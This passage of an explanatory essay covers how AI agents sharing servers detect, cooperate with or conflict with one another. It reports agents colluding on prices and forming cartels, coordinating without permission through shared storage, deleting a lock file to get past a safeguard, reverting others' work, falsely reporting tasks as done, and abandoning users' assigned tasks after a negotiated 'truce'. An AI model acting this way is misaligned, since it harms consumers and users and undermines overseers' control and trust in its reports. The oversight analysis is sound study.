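All the agents looked at the notes once at the start, when the notes were still empty. Nearly all the agents given the instruction looked again after their partner had written something, but none did without it. Other models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote nothing in 100 runs of the original version, but it succeeded every time when the notes already contained what it needed. Across both versions and all models, an agent saw that another agent had left an entry in 501 runs, and in 493 of those, one of the agents went on to read such an entry.

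Most of these agents cooperated without detecting a co-actor. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had needed a partner's result and read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another party, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. Twenty of the 21 did so before seeing any entry but their own, apparently guessing from the wording of the task. The agents don't seem to have written for a reader either, since GPT-6 Astra agents stored results about as often in private notes as in shared ones. They checked again in every run when instructed to, and in roughly half of the runs without that instruction.

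Two agents working on unrelated problems both saved an answer under the name "eighth_term", and the later entry, 77, replaced the earlier one, 52. When the agent that had written 52 looked again, it found 77, decided that "the cached 77 is incorrect", and submitted 52. Like the coding agent that found a 4 in its configuration file, it had discovered that something had changed its work, but it treated the change as an error.

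This cooperation was easy because the agents had no conflicting interests, and the problems suggested what to call each half. It shows that agents can help each other without knowing it, but not that detecting a co-actor would make them more helpful.

### Do copies cooperate better?

The agents in each run were also copies of the same model, so they were more likely to choose the same names for their notes. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a study by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models.

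Agents that can't talk can coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, such as Grand Central Station for strangers who have to meet in New York. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) cites research in which language models often found focal points as well as people did. In another study it cites, agents coordinated without communicating when they knew their partners ran on the same model, but did worse once there were more than a few interchangeable agents.

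The same similarity is harmful when agents need to choose different things. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time. Each needed its own branch, a separate line of changes to the code, but 18 of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two agents picked at random had chosen the same name was at least 35%. Adding a random four-digit number to the end of each name would have reduced the chance of any name being shared within the group to about 4%, even if all 30 agents had started with the same one.

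Copies can also overload a shared resource. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents started programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Making more requests helps an agent only if the others don't do the same, but a copy should expect that they will.

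Agents that know they are copies could use that knowledge to cooperate. If two copies always made the same choice in the assurance game, they could get only 3 points each or 1 point each, so both should accommodate. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents, which could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, losing much of their reward. Copies on a server also don't stay identical for long. After the accident in the assurance game, one agent has lost a process and the other has noticed nothing, so the first can't assume that the second will choose as it does.

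Cooperation also depends on the model. In the game-building experiment, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed many changes that conflicted with one another, then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Every group consisted of copies of the same model, so similarity alone doesn't explain how well they cooperated.

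### When cooperation is unwanted

Cooperation between agents can harm everyone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each 10 wholesale, and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of prices to match one another to the penny.

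A public board makes it possible for sellers to avoid competing, because everyone can see a price cut and respond to it. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item and share 30 customers, who buy from the cheapest. At a price of 15, each seller sells 10 items and makes a profit of 50 per round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all the customers and makes 149.70. If the others then cut their prices to 10, nobody makes a profit, and after two such rounds the first seller has lost 100, slightly more than the 99.70 it gained. The same visibility would help two coding agents avoid a conflict.

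Identical prices don't prove collusion, since fierce competition would also bring sellers to the same price, close to 10. Anthropic describes the agents without direct communication as colluding but doesn't report how far above cost their prices were. Agents that talk about colluding also may not do it. Lütje cites experiments by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents planned to collude and then didn't.

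Training can affect whether agents cooperate with co-actors they detect. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels in a simulated competition between vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training that made the models resist hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when the company left this training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson expects training for full cooperation to have a drawback too, because agents that readily defer to a group are easier to draw into collusion.

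In several cases in 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately found one another through shared resources and coordinated without permission. In one of these cases, Lütje found no robust link between coordination and documented progress. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any storage that agents share as a communication channel. Developers should give agents separate storage where they don't want them to share it, and otherwise record who wrote each entry. The agent that found 77 in place of its own answer would also have learned from such a record that another agent had put it there.

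## What should an agent do before it knows who else is there?

After two reversions, the coding agent on the shared server puts the probability of a hostile agent at 21%. That is too low to justify locking the other party out. The coding agent can carry on with its work, impose the lockout anyway, or find out more first.

In the earlier example, leaving a hostile agent alone does 5 units of harm and locking out an innocent party does 10. Carrying on therefore has an expected harm of 0.21 × 5, or about 1, and a lockout has an expected harm of 0.79 × 10, or about 8. If a check could establish for certain whether the other party was hostile, the agent could avoid both kinds of harm by locking out only a hostile party. Such a check is worth up to about 1 unit, the harm the agent would otherwise expect from carrying on.

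If p is the probability of hostility, a conclusive check is worth the smaller of 5p and 10 × (1 − p). This value is 0.1 when p is 2%, rises to 3.3 at the 67% threshold for a lockout, and falls to 0.5 at 95%. An agent therefore gains the most from checking first when the evidence only narrowly favors retaliation.

Few real checks are conclusive. The extra settings file that the agent used as a probe disappears about 17% of the time, and when it does, the probability of hostility rises to 75%. A lockout then has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 3.75 for carrying on, so switching to a lockout reduces the expected loss by 1.25. If the file survives, the agent carries on, as it would have without the probe. On average, the probe therefore reduces the expected loss by only 0.17 × 1.25, or about 0.2. Waiting for a third reversion wouldn't change the agent's decision, since it can't raise the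 probability of hostility above 22%.

A check is also less valuable if an enemy can do harm while the agent investigates. If the enemy does 2 of its 5 units of harm in that time, even a conclusive check prevents only 0.21 × 3, or about 0.6, units of harm.

### Logs, notes and pauses

The agent has several ways to find out more or to limit the damage while it doesn't know.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it costs | How it can fail |
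|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and version history | Which account made the change, when, and sometimes why | A few minutes | An enemy with enough rights can alter them |
| Prefer reversible steps | Whether anyone objects while the agent can still undo its work | Some time and storage | An enemy can delete any backup it can reach |
| Leave a signed note | What the other party wants, if it answers | A minute, and some privacy | An enemy can lie in reply, and a mechanism won't reply |
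| Pause | How long a change survives when the agent leaves it alone | Working time | An enemy may want exactly this delay |
| Ask the human in charge | What that person wants and who else has permission to be there | A wait and the person's attention | The agent may ask the wrong person or get no answer |

It makes sense for an agent to start with the check that takes the least effort. Suppose reading the logs takes 0.05 units of effort and settles the matter 60% of the time, while asking the user takes 0.5 units. If the agent reads the logs first and asks only when they don't help, it uses 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25 units on average, half as much as if it always asked.

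Reversible steps make mistakes less harmful, which lowers the threshold for acting. If the coding agent suspends the other account instead of deleting it, the harm from a wrongful lockout might be 3 instead of 10. The threshold then falls from 67% to 3/(3 + 5), or about 38%. But the other party can't tell that the suspension is temporary and may retaliate before the coding agent lifts it. The agent can save a copy of its own work without risking retaliation.

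A useful note gives the agent's task, the changes it has made and the person who assigned the work. A typed name doesn't prove who wrote the note, since anyone can type one. A cryptographic signature shows which key signed the note, but not whether its contents are true. An enemy can write a friendly note, just as it can make a promise in the assurance game. Even an honest note can be wrong, since some agents studied by Shapira and colleagues reported that they had completed tasks when the system's state showed otherwise.

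The agent learns little from pausing if it leaves the 4 in place, because nobody then has anything to undo. If it leaves the 8 in place and waits, it can at least measure how long the 8 lasts. Also, if an agent always stops after an unexpected change, an enemy can easily halt it by continuing to change files.

Asking a human works only if the agent asks the right one. Ash, the agent that reset its own email, asked for confirmation first, but it asked the researcher who wanted the email deleted, not its owner. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. Such agents can carry out well-defined tasks, but they don't reliably recognize when to hand a decision to their owner, which level 3 requires.

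### What Codex agents do about unexpected changes

OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex tells the agent to stop and ask about unexpected changes, and forbids Git commands that discard changes wholesale unless the user has requested or approved them. But it also tells the agent to act on reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with questions "unless truly blocked". On a busy server, asking about every change could take much of an agent's time. If the agent meets one harmless change per hour of work and the user takes 20 minutes to answer, the agent spends a quarter of its time waiting.

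*lha 1.0.2*, a third-party software package, contains what appear to be OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5, with Codex renamed "LHA". Under these instructions, the agent assumes that unexpected changes came from the user or from generated output. It ignores changes unrelated to its task and works with the rest. It asks the user only if the changes make the task impossible.

On the server, an agent with the older instructions would stop at the first reversion. One with the newer instructions would leave the number at 4 and look for another way to speed up the service. Neither agent would change it back to 8 without asking. Neither set of instructions mentions another AI agent as a possible source of the change.

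The newer rule has not replaced the older one everywhere. Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, a copy of a file from Codex release 0.148.0-alpha.5, still contains the rule to stop and ask. OpenAI says Codex comes with separate instructions for different models. Two Codex agents on the same server could therefore respond differently to each other's edits, one by stopping and the other by working around them.

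Users also report agents that do neither. In *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a complaint on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user describes an agent that compared file versions at the end of its tasks. It mistook edits by the user or another agent for unintended changes and tried to revert them. Reading the version history was sensible, but the agent apparently assumed that nobody wanted the changes it hadn't made itself.

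Newer models can ask questions without stopping work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can ask the user a question in Codex while continuing any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. Because asking this way delays the work much less, an agent can ask on weaker suspicion that another actor is present.

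OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that the model is more inclined to ask questions, which can make it stop when users expect it to continue. It suggests a prompt that lets the agent take reversible and read-only steps without asking permission. OpenAI separately advises prompting a model to stop for clarification only if the task changes significantly, the model is blocked, the user has a decision to make, or the next step is irreversible or destructive.

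These rules depend on the agent's judgment of what is reversible. Stopping another agent's process looks reversible because someone can start it again, but if the process was six hours into a calculation and had saved nothing, those hours are lost.

### Workspaces, locks and registries

Developers can also leave agents less to guess, most simply by giving each one its own workspace. Git, for example, supports worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project that share one version history. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default write only in its active workspace and needs approval to edit files elsewhere. If every agent on a server works under such limits, an unexpected change in one agent's private workspace most likely comes from that agent's own programs or its user.

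Separate workspaces postpone some conflicts until someone combines the changes, and they don't cover everything agents share. In Anthropic's turf war, the agents had separate virtual machines but still fought over the one service they all had to change.

Agents that work separately can still coordinate. In another experiment, Anthropic gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine and had them look for security flaws in 15 software projects, using a shared forum to coordinate. The Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (pieces of text). Agents running the same model independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and within those directories the two methods were about equally efficient. The forum therefore didn't clearly make the search more efficient,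 but it let agents specialize and review one another's findings without sharing a workspace.

Where agents must share a file, a lock can make them take turns. An agent claims the file, edits it and releases it, while the others wait. If the agent crashes before it releases the lock, the others could wait forever, so many systems let locks expire. Another method is to check versions when saving:

1. The agent reads the configuration file and notes that it is version 12.
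2. It prepares its edit.
3. The system saves the edit only if the file is still at version 12.
4. If someone has changed the file in the meantime, the agent has to read it again first.

This prevents agents from overwriting a change they haven't seen. But the system has to enforce the rule, since an agent with enough permissions may remove the obstacle, as one did in *ClashBench* by deleting Git's lock file. Locks also don't resolve conflicts between agents' goals. If the agents in the turf war had taken turns, each would still have replaced the previous agent's backend.

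An agent identifier is a label that stays attached to an agent's actions. A registry links the label to an owner, a task and a person to contact. If the log shows that agent 17 restored the 4, and the registry shows that agent 17 is running a large calculation for another team, the coding agent no longer has to infer its goal from memory shortages and commit messages.

A registry is most informative if nearly all innocent agents use it. Suppose 2% of agents are hostile, and 10% of those are registered. If 90% of innocent agents are registered, a missing entry multiplies the odds that an agent is hostile by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the probability from 2% to about 16%. If only half of innocent agents are registered, the probability rises to just 3.5%, so an agent that treats every missing entry as a sign of an intruder will raise many false alarms.

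Identifiers could also give agents a reason to behave well. Anthropic points out that reputations and courts help keep people honest, and that agents don't yet have anything equivalent. With stable identifiers, an agent could look up whether another agent had kept earlier agreements. But Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. A name in a log may be false, and even a verified name doesn't show that the agent using it has permission to change a particular file.

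Common standards are at an early stage. Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorization and security among its priorities.

### Intruder or colleague?

Many security teams "assume breach", planning as if an attacker had already got in. They verify each request and give every account as few rights as possible. Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide to running agents in isolated environments called sandboxes, recommends similar caution about an agent's work. It advises users to treat files the agent has changed like a pull request from an untrusted contributor, and to review them before trusting them on their own machines. Besides source code, these files can include scripts that Git runs automatically and the settings of build tools.

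One reason to presume that an unseen agent is a colleague with conflicting orders is that most agents in a company's workspace were started by someone in the company. Another is that wrongly presuming hostility can turn a harmless agent into an opponent, as in the turf war. A defender of assuming breach could answer that attackers benefit from looking like colleagues, and that an agent which always finds an innocent explanation will eventually miss a real attack.

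Most precautions don't require a choice between these views. Reviewing a colleague's pull request doesn't harm the colleague, and neither does keeping backups or giving administrator rights only to agents that need them. The coding agent can do all this while believing that the other party is probably innocent. It can also assume that the other party means well without taking orders from it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* that obeyed strangers were mistaken about who had the authority to instruct them, whether or not the strangers meant well.

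The main disagreement is over how openly and how quickly the agent should act. If it leaves a note in the shared directory, a colleague can avoid a conflict, but an intruder would learn that someone has noticed them and which files matter. A security team may prefer to watch quietly or cut off access at once.

How far the agent goes should depend on what is at stake. If the server holds customer records and leaving a hostile agent alone would do 100 units of harm instead of 5, the expected harm is 21 from carrying on and still 7.9 from a lockout, so a suspicion of 21% would justify a lockout. But a conclusive answer from the security team would be worth waiting for unless a hostile agent could do more than about 38 units of harm in the meantime (7.9/0.21). The agent could also ask the team to carry out any lockout, since they are more likely to know which accounts belong there.

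### When a truce abandons a user

In the tournaments that some Mythos 5 agents held, the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned. It is harder to decide whether agents should be free to do this than whether they should stop fighting. Anthropic says people want agents that can make important decisions unsupervised, but that more autonomy makes agents harder to oversee and correct.

In the agents' favor, their tasks were incompatible, so at least two users were going to be disappointed. Endless sabotage would have helped none of the users, and a speed test is a better way to choose than a lockout. But nobody had asked for the fastest backend. The user who wanted Go may have had a team that knew only Go and would have had no use for a slightly faster Rust version.

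*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the authority to accept the result passed from the users to the agents. It proposes four kinds of rules that agents can't negotiate away:

- Limits on the resources they use.
- Conditions under which the system halts them and returns the decision to a human.
- Minimal permissions.
- An independent check on whether they have done what the user wanted.

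When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, a prompt that made one of them CEO changed little. Anthropic's blog post attributes this to the CEO being unable to cancel work or control budgets. Anthropic didn't test its proposals in the post, but a result from OpenAI suggests that outside checks can help. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, an automatic reviewer reduced the score for misaligned outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra, which had less room to improve. These tasks tested misbehavior in general, not conflicts between agents.

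Agents can also agree to a ceasefire without choosing a winner. In the turf war, they could have restored the original Python backend, finished the three migrations in separate branches and reported the conflict to all three users, along with the speed measurements. This would have taken little more work than a tournament, which also needs all three versions. If nobody had answered, the Python service would have kept running and the users could still have chosen later.
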